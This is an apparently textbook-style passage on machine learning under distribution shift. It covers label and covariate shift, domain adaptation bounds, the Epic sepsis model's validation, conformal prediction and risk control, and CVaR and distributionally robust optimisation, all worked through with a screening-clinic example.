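| True prevalence | Estimate, repeated correction | Estimate, error rates | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, repeated correction | Accuracy, true prevalence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
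| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy and did almost no harm when the data distribution had not changed. But both methods overestimated low prevalences. In the clinic's new region, estimating a prevalence of 3% instead of 2% would bring back the unnecessary treatments.

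### When two explanations fit the same scores

At the clinic in the new region, 24.7% of patients get the higher score of 0.3, compared with 30% before. If this drop is due to label shift, prevalence is 2% and the score should be 0.073 instead. But the drop could also be due to covariate shift, for example because the region's population is slightly younger. In that case 0.3 is still right, prevalence is 8.5%, and the clinic should go on treating these patients.

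Collecting more scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because they predict exactly the same scores. A statistical test that Saerens and colleagues recommend for detecting a change in prevalence would not help, since it assumes label shift. Wrongly treating a patient whose true probability is 0.073 adds 0.27 to the expected loss, whereas wrongly leaving a patient untreated whose true probability is 0.3 adds 2.0.

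A few diagnoses would help the clinic tell covariate shift from label shift. Among 50 high-scoring patients, about 15 should be ill under covariate shift and about 4 under label shift.

### A bound for shifts of any kind

Ben-David and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not assume a particular kind of shift. Their examples include a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user with different email. For every rule h in a set of rules, they proved that

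new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the old and new inputs differ with respect to this set of rules. Any two rules disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates across all pairs of rules. It is never larger than twice the total variation distance, and is usually smaller, because it ignores differences that could not affect any of the rules. It requires no labels, and developers can approximate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets are far apart.

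The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data that any single rule in the set can achieve. If one rule works well on both, λ is small.

The proof has three steps. First, the new error of h is at most the new error of this best joint rule plus the rate at which h disagrees with it on new inputs. Second, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate of disagreement on old inputs. Third, the rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most the old error of h plus the old error of the joint rule. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the joint rule's old and new errors.

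The guarantee is loose in practice, partly because estimating d from samples requires an extra allowance for chance. For weighted sums of ten measurements, 21,900 unlabelled records from each population and 95% confidence, this allowance alone is about 0.42. A million records from each population only reduce it to about 0.07. The bound is loose even when the two populations are identical. The clinic's lowest possible error rate is 10%, achieved by calling everybody healthy, so λ is 0.2 and the bound allows the error rate to triple.

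Developers also can't calculate λ without labels from the new population, because one of the two error rates that make up λ is measured there. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight, as in the earlier example, the photographs stay the same, so d is 0, and a good classifier's error before the swap is close to 0. But every rule is wrong about each photograph either before the swap or after it, so λ is 1. The bound is then at least 1, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so any collection of unlabelled records is exactly as probable after the shift as before.

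A few labels from the new population change the situation. Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a mixture of the two error rates,

α × (error on new examples) + (1 − α) × (error on old examples).

As α rises towards 1, the difference between the populations matters less, but the result depends more on a small sample. The best α depends on how much the populations differ and on the number of examples from each. On a sentiment classification problem, an intermediate α did better than using only old examples, using only new ones, or weighting all examples equally.

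### What is impossible without new labels

The bound gives sufficient conditions for success, but a cleverer method might need less. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some rule in the set has low error on both populations, and the shift is a covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining two cannot guarantee success for any method that has only old labelled examples and new unlabelled ones.

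Assuming covariate shift therefore helps less than its popularity suggests. They also found pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, where importance weighting greatly improves the result for one and ruins it for the other. A developer with only these data cannot tell which problem she has.

Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions, including that one of a small set of candidate rules makes no errors on the new population. In some of these settings, though, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new population, which often cost much less than diagnoses. Unlabelled data can therefore replace many labels when the right assumption holds, but the assumption has to come from elsewhere.

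### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%.

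The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If we borrow the screening clinic's losses of 9 and 1, treating only the flagged patients has a loss of 0.56 per hospitalisation, against 0.60 for ignoring the model.

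Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined, not from different patients. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a co-author said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The same patient can have sepsis under one definition and not the other, so this part of the gap is a concept shift. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

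Results varied widely elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies with 922,754 cases in total, and attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that in sicker patients, sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems.

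That pattern limits what correcting for label shift could have achieved. The AUC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with and without sepsis. Under pure label shift, both distributions are the same at every hospital, so the AUC would be too. If very ill patients without sepsis get high scores, adjusting the prevalence cannot rank them below patients with sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different kind of model, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same encounters. The table gives the score threshold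 at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | Non-sepsis encounters flagged | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Even after local fine-tuning, a threshold chosen at Emory would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The authors recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because Epic changed the model's design at the same time. The study also left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were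 still using the model's first version.

### Benchmarks and pretrained models

A single hospital model may be unusually bad, so researchers also built collections of test problems with natural shifts in the data. The best known is WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. One of its problems is detecting tumours in microscope images from several hospitals. Networks trained in the ordinary way correctly classified about 93% of new images from the training hospitals, but about 70% of images from a hospital they had not seen.

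Many researchers have proposed training methods for domain generalisation, which means doing well on new populations without any data from them. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared leading methods on seven image collections, tuning all of them with equal care. None clearly beat ordinary empirical risk minimisation. The gains reported in earlier papers apparently came partly from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one.

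Pretraining on much broader data helped more. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model trained on 400 million captioned images, recognised about 60% of a set of sketches of ImageNet objects. A conventional network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs recognised about 25%. But CLIP's training images came from the web, which contains many sketches. In a 2025 paper, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches, paintings and other renditions from a set of web images and trained similar models on the rest. They found that much of such models' success on these kinds of pictures had depended on seeing similar ones in training.

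On this evidence, pretraining narrows the gap largely by leaving fewer inputs that are new to the model. This helps with covariate shift, where weighting can't make up for kinds of input missing from the training data. But pretraining can't correct for a particular hospital defining sepsis differently.

### Causal and invariant predictors

Another approach uses only relations that should hold everywhere. If smoking causes a disease through the same biological process in every region, the probability of disease given smoking and the other causes should be the same in every region. A feature that accompanies the disease without causing it, such as the brand of scanner at a hospital that treats many severe cases, may stop predicting it elsewhere. A model that uses all the direct causes and nothing else stays as accurate for each combination of causes when other features change, as long as the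 process that produces the disease stays the same.

Usually nobody has a complete list of causes. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed finding them by looking for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same across several environments, such as hospitals or time periods. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2019 with invariant risk minimisation, which trains a network to represent its inputs so that the same final classifier works best in every training environment.

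Critics have questioned both invariant risk minimisation and its goal of relying on causal features. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that the method can need more training environments than there are misleading features, and that it can fail badly with nonlinear relations unless the new data resemble the training data. In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested models on 16 prediction problems involving health, employment and other social data. Models using every feature were more accurate than models using only causal features, in both the original populations and new ones.

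Their result doesn't contradict the theory, which protects against the worst possible change in the other features. The changes in their data were evidently milder, and the non-causal features were still useful. The loss from dropping such features is especially clear in diagnosis, because symptoms and many blood markers are effects of a disease. Suppose the screening clinic stopped using blood markers, and age and history alone gave everybody a disease probability of about 0.1. Its risk would then be 0.9 per person in every region with the same prevalence. The model that uses the markers has a risk of 0.3 in the original region and 0.47 among the older patients.

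## Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities without correcting them for shift. It outputs a set of possible outcomes, such as "flu or pneumonia", that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 1999, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues published a simpler "split" version in 2002.

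### The split conformal method

Suppose a model divides a probability of 1 among several diagnoses, and a hospital wants sets that miss the true diagnosis at most a fraction α of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a score for how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that outcome.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and calculate the score of each case's true outcome.
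3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, each set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for flu, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.15 for bronchitis gets the set "flu or pneumonia", while a patient with 0.95 for flu gets only "flu".

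The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If we break ties at random, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so its rank is 90 or lower with probability 90/100. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores rank below it, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score and the set includes the true diagnosis.

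The argument does not assume that the model is accurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to true outcomes, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets, but coverage stays at 90% or more. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the sets must include every outcome.

The same ranking argument works outside diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses it to decide when to stop programs that often find the best solution to a planning problem long before they can prove it is the best. The stopping rule cut running time by over 60%. For a new problem from the same distribution, it guarantees a solution within 0.1% of the best with 95% probability.

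### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over new patients and over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The hospital has only one calibration set, and with 99 cases per set, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how coverage varies between calibration sets by drawing 1,000 sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%. A slightly higher cut-off, based on the binomial distribution, raised that share to 90.4% and increased the average prediction set from 1.8 to 2.0 of the 1,000 classes. Guaranteeing coverage with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set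 requires at least 29 calibration cases for 90% coverage and 299 for 99%.

Long and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's first choice was right 71.7% of the time. Prediction sets calibrated on 1,000 questions included the right answer 90.1% of the time on average and contained an average of 1.76 of the four options. Again, only 55.7% of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%. They drew the calibration and test questions at random from the same pool, so exchangeability held by design.

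Coverage can also vary between groups of patients. If 90% of patients belong to one group, and the sets cover 95% of that group but 45% of the other patients, average coverage is (0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 45%) = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the sets are wrong for most of the smaller group.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without either making assumptions about the distribution or giving useless sets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, therefore looked for weaker guarantees that are still possible. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the known impossibility result for continuous inputs, such as a blood value measured to unlimited precision. The calibration set almost never contains a patient with exactly the same value as the new patient. A distribution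 could therefore fit all the records and still behave completely differently at that value, and only a set that rules out nothing keeps the guarantee under all such distributions.

The hospital can get guarantees for a limited number of groups by calculating a separate cut-off for each, but it has to name the groups in advance and find enough calibration cases in each.

The groups can also be outcomes, such as "ill" and "healthy". Suppose nine of the screening clinic's 99 calibration patients are ill. The model gives every patient a probability of illness of either 0.3 or 1/70, so the 90 healthy patients have scores of 0.3 or less and the nine ill patients have scores of 0.7 or more. The cut-off is then 0.3, and every new patient gets the set "healthy". These sets have 90% coverage because 90% of patients are healthy, but they are wrong for every ill patient. If the clinic instead set the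 cut-off using only the ill calibration patients, to get 80% coverage among ill patients, the sets for higher-risk patients would normally include both "healthy" and "ill".

### Controlling other losses

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), replaces the miss rate with the average of any loss between 0 and B, provided that the loss never rises as a setting λ becomes more cautious. The method chooses the least cautious λ for which

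[n × R̂(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases and α is now the highest acceptable expected loss. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

The formula assigns the new case the worst possible loss. Someone who knew the new case's real loss could choose a λ that was no more cautious and still keep the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss under that λ would also be at most α. The method's λ is at least as cautious, so its loss is no higher. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, it allows nine misses, which again gives the 90th smallest score.

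The clinic could use this to limit the harm from missed cases. Lowering the probability threshold for treatment never increases the number of missed cases, so the condition on the loss holds. Suppose the clinic wants an expected loss from missed cases of at most 0.1 per person and has 999 calibration patients. If it misses m cases among them, the formula requires (9m + 9)/1,000 ≤ 0.1, so it should lower the threshold until it misses at most ten cases.

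The clinic can't use the method in the same way for its total loss, because lowering the threshold also adds unnecessary treatments. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that when a loss can rise as well as fall, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which replaces each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the same setting or any more cautious one. This is useless for the clinic because the most cautious setting treats everybody. Every healthy patient would count as an unnecessary treatment at every setting, and the average loss could not fall below about 0.9.

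*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, losses that only fall make the choice of λ stable, meaning that one extra case can't change it in a harmful way. Second, this stability limits the risk. A developer who can show that a method is stable for some other reason can therefore still get a guarantee.

### From sets to actions

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, examined how a risk-averse person should act on a prediction set. She wants the highest utility she can count on with probability 1 − α, a criterion known in finance as value at risk. They proved that if she knows only the set and its coverage, the max-min rule gives her the best protection against an unfavourable data distribution. For each action, she finds the worst result among the outcomes in the set,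 then takes the action whose worst result is best. In the clinic, treatment has a loss of at most 1, while no treatment could have a loss of 9. The clinic therefore treats patients whose set includes both states and doesn't treat those whose set contains only "healthy".

The main objection to using standard sets this way is that they don't depend on the user's losses. With nine ill patients among the 99 calibration patients, every set is "healthy", so the clinic treats nobody and has a risk of 0.9 per person. With ten, the cut-off rises to 0.7, the sets for the 300 higher-risk patients include both states, and the risk falls to 0.3. Requiring 99% coverage can cause the opposite problem. The cut-off is then the highest of the 99 scores, and if even one low-risk calibration patient was ill, every set includes both states, so the clinic treats everybody and its risk is again 0.9. All these sets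 meet their coverage targets, but only those with the 0.7 cut-off lead to good decisions.

Kiyani and colleagues build the prediction sets from the utilities. For each patient and each possible level of coverage, their method finds the action with the highest guaranteed utility at that level. It then gives some patients more coverage and others less, to make the average guaranteed utility as high as possible while keeping overall coverage at 1 − α. A single number, set using calibration cases, controls this division. If those cases are exchangeable with the new one, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

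They tested the method on chest X-rays of people who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The possible actions were doing nothing, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Maximising expected utility with a calibrated model gave the highest average utility but recommended doing nothing for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the new method reduced this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. It also had higher average utility than three methods that combined other conformal sets with the max-min rule.

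The comparison is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks, because the utilities favoured doing nothing. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy person and 0 for a COVID-19 patient, while further testing scored 4 for a healthy person and 8 for a patient. If these are the only two possible conditions, doing nothing has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of COVID-19 is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If missing a case is much worse than these scores imply, the table should give it a lower utility. Changing the 0 to −50 would lower the threshold to about 0.09.

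Value at risk also does not depend on how bad the results are in the excluded fraction α. For the screening clinic with α = 0.1, the best policy by this criterion is to treat nobody, because that has a loss of zero with 90% probability. The loss of 9 for everyone else does not affect the choice. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that users may need separate guarantees for each true condition and that utilities can be hard to specify.

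### Coverage after a shift

If new cases come from a different distribution, the ranking argument fails. Missing the true outcome is an event like any other, so the bound on risk from total variation distance applies here too:

new coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

When the share of the clinic's patients at 0.3 doubles, the distance is 0.3, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 60%. If every set is "healthy", actual coverage falls to 81%, because 19% of the older patients are ill.

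*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more precise bound for data that change over time. A developer fixes a weight for each calibration case in advance, for example giving more weight to recent ones. Coverage then falls by at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, each measuring how much the distribution of scores would change if that case and the new one swapped places. Changes in the patients that don't affect the scores therefore don't reduce coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. In one example, the total variation bound guaranteed no useful coverage, while the new bound supported an interval with 90% coverage.

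A developer can also enlarge the sets in advance to allow for a shift of a stated size. Long and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. They calibrated on 1,000 clean images and aimed for 90% coverage. Under Gaussian noise, coverage without the adjustment was 87% at the mildest level and 50% at the most severe.

Three of the adjusted methods assumed that up to 2% of the scores could change by any amount and the rest by up to 0.002. One of them also used distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst distribution within a stated distance. The table gives results for the mildest motion blur.

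| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets giving at least 90% | Median set size | Trials with all 1,000 classes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Adjusted for average coverage | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Adjusted for coverage from most calibration sets | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

The adjustments worked but produced larger sets. Long and colleagues had also picked the allowance so that the method for average coverage would reach 90% at the mildest level of corruption, whereas a hospital would have to guess the allowance. Every method got worse as the corruption became more severe. In their driving experiment, prediction regions calibrated on vehicles going straight covered only 66.9% of turning ones. Restoring 90% coverage again required larger regions, with the radius increasing from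 20 metres to at least 30.

Language models lose reliability in the same way. Saeed and colleagues had their models answer only when the conformal set contained a single option. Under the shifts they tested, the error rate among answered questions exceeded 10% in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. Shift may not have been the only cause, because coverage doesn't limit this error rate even without a shift. For example, coverage is still 90% if half the questions get a single option and 15% of those answers are wrong, while the larger sets for the other half miss the correct answer 5% of the time.

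### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the coverage guarantee without a guess about the size of the shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighting each calibration score in proportion to how much more common that kind of input has become. The cut-off is the lowest score for which the scores at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the cut-off rises when harder cases become more common and falls when easier ones do.

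For the clinic's older patients, the weights are 2 for higher-risk calibration patients and 0.57 for the others. If nine of the 99 calibration patients are ill and all nine are in the higher-risk group, scores of 0.3 or less have only about 80% of the weight. The cut-off rises to 0.7, the prediction sets for higher-risk patients include both states, and coverage rises from 81% to over 99%.

The usual conditions for importance weighting still apply, including the one in *KMM-CP* (2026) that the calibration data cover every kind of new input. The smaller effective sample size also makes coverage more variable (*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, 2024). A new patient with a very large weight may get an uninformative set. If 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1 and the new patient's weight is more than 11, the calibration scores have less than 90% of the total weight,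 so the set has to include every outcome.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that some guarantees exaggerate how much weighting reduces the effective sample size. In its example, the weight is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But the group makes up only about 1% of new cases, and the usual formula gives an effective sample size of more than three-quarters of the original.

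### Adaptive conformal inference

When outcomes arrive soon after predictions, a program can correct its sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The program starts with a target miss rate α and uses an adjustable rate αₜ to set the cut-off for case t. It then updates this rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

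where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The rate stays constant on average only if there are nine successes for every miss.

This works for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every outcome, so the next prediction can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and the next prediction must miss. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

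[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT).

With the numbers above and α₁ = 0.1, this is 91/T. The miss rate can be at most 19.1% after 1,000 patients and at most 10.9% after 10,000.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. During an outbreak, the sets might miss the true outcome for many patients in a row, and later sets might restore the average by being too large to be useful. A program that ignored all patient data, giving the full list of outcomes nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, would also have exactly 90% coverage.

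Researchers have tried to improve the method's short-term performance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version that adapts to how quickly the data change, and bounds its coverage error over shorter periods if coverage varies smoothly with αₜ. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a version that also revises its earlier predictions as new data arrive, and proves that the long-run miss rate still approaches α. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking the steps suitably preserves the long-run guarantee for fixed, bounded scores and lets the cut-off settle at the right value when the data are i.i.d.

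All these versions need the true outcome of each case. A clinic that confirms the diagnosis only for patients it treats would never learn of the cases it missed, so it could not count them in the update.

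## Tail risk and worst-case distributions

An expected loss can be low even when a few outcomes are disastrous. Suppose a gamble has a loss of 0, 1 or 50 with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the alternative is a sure loss of 1. The expected losses are 0.59 and 1, so the Bayes decision rule chooses the gamble. But over the worst 10% of outcomes, the gamble's average loss is (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 50) / 0.1 = 5.9, while the sure loss is still 1. Dietterich gives an example from conservation, where a policy can have a good expected result even though the endangered species dies out 25% of the time.

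### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a is the average loss over the worst fraction a of outcomes. At a = 1 it equals the expected loss, and as a falls towards 0 it approaches the highest possible loss. For the gamble, it is 0.59 at a = 1, 5.9 at 0.1, 10.8 at 0.05 and 50 at 0.01. The sure loss has the lower CVaR at every level below 0.59. (Writers on finance usually state the level as 1 − a, so their 90% CVaR covers the worst 10%.)

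Value at risk, the criterion in Kiyani and colleagues' work on prediction sets, is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least 1 − a. At a = 0.1 it is 0 for the gamble. It doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are, and it can discourage people from spreading their risks. Suppose a lender has $100, and each of two independent loans has an 8% chance of losing all the money put into it. Putting everything into one loan has a value at risk of $0, because there is a 92% chance of no loss. Splitting the money equally raises the chance of some loss to about 15%, so the value at risk rises to $50, while CVaR falls from $80 to about $53.

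Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is also the solution to a simple minimisation problem:

CVaRₐ(L) = min over c of { c + (1/a) × E[max(L − c, 0)] }.

Raising c by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts P(L > c)/a times the step from the second. This lowers the sum as long as losses above c have a probability greater than a, so the value at risk always minimizes it. For the gamble at a = 0.1, c = 0 gives 0.59/0.1 = 5.9, and c = 2 gives 2 + (0.01 × 48)/0.1 = 6.8. The original proof applied only to loss distributions without jumps, and a follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the result to discrete losses like these.

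With this formula, a developer can minimise CVaR without first identifying the worst cases. She replaces the expectation with an average over records, then adjusts the model and c together. If each record's loss is a convex function of the decision, the whole expression is convex too, so any local minimum is global. But the estimate relies on little data when a is small. At a = 0.01, only about 100 of 10,000 records have losses above the best c.

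### CVaR as a worst-case expected loss

CVaR also measures how much harm wrong probabilities can do. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of the outcomes but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/a. To make the expected loss as high as possible, the adversary multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by 1/a, then that of the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities sum to 1. The outcomes that receive this weight had a total probability of a, and all the others now have none. The new expected loss is therefore the average over the worst fraction a:

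CVaRₐ(L) = max of E_Q[L] over all distributions Q with Q(s) ≤ P(s)/a for every outcome s.

For the gamble at a = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of 0.01 to 0.10 and the probability of 0.09 to 0.90, which leaves no probability for the loss of 0. The expected loss is 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, as before.

This is a special case of a general theorem that every coherent measure of risk that scales with the size of the losses is the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. Rockafellar (2007) discusses coherent measures in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They reduce a distribution of losses to one number and meet a few conditions. For example, an option that never loses more than another must not get a worse score. Scoring options by the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation breaks this condition. A free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of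 winning $10 has a mean loss of −$1 and a standard deviation of $3, so the mean plus one standard deviation is $2, which is worse than the $0 for having no ticket.

CVaRₐ therefore limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction a of the data, including groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up a fraction g of the data, restricting the data to that group multiplies its members' probabilities by 1/g and everyone else's by 0. If g is at least a, the adversary could have made this change, so the group's average loss is at most CVaRₐ. When the screening clinic treats its 300 higher-risk patients out of 1,000, the worst 10% of outcomes are 10 missed cases and 90 unnecessary treatments, with an average loss of (90 + 90)/100 = 1.8. No group that makes up at least 10% of the clinic's patients can have a higher average loss.

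Treating everybody would lower the CVaR at the same level to 1, but triple the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.9 per person. The clinic could also identify the patients with the worst 100 outcomes only in hindsight. In 2019 John Duchi, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Hongseok Namkoong proposed protecting only groups defined by their inputs. Under their approach, the clinic would average over outcomes first and then find the worst 10% of patients. Treating only the 300 gives them an expected loss of 0.7 each, and the other patients 0.13. Treating everybody gives the low-risk patients 0.99 each, so the Bayes decision rule is now better by both measures. This narrower protection covers covariate shift, but not a change in the probability of disease for a given input.

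### Distributionally robust optimisation

CVaR allows one particular set of alternative distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the developer choose the set, then looks for the decision rule h that solves

minimise over h the maximum over Q in the set of E_Q[L(y, h(x))].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets defined by a few such averages include some implausible distributions. For example, the gamble above has almost the same mean and variance as a fair coin toss between a loss of 5.6 and a gain of 4.4.

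When there are enough records, developers usually start from the distribution of the records and include everything within a stated distance of it. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q, P) = Σ Q(s) ln(Q(s) / P(s)).

Even a radius of 0.01 allows the probability of the gamble's loss of 50 to rise from 1% to about 2.7%. The worst expected loss is then about 1.44, so a robust decision-maker chooses the sure loss. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out a limitation of this measure. If an outcome never appears in the records, any distribution that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away, so the set excludes that distribution however large the radius.

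The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move. Shifting 1% of patients' blood values by 10 units and shifting everyone's by 0.1 units both give a distance of 0.1. The set can therefore include patients who match none in the records, if they are near enough to recorded ones. The developer must decide what counts as near, as with a Gaussian process.

If the data distribution won't change, the set only has to allow for the limited number of records. Statistical results give a radius at which a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability, and this radius shrinks as data accumulate. But Long and colleagues note that the radius depends on properties of the distribution that the developer doesn't know, whereas conformal prediction needs only exchangeability. The old records can't determine the radius needed for a future shift. A hospital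 might measure how much its patients changed in previous years, or how much hospitals differ, and assume that the next change will be no larger.

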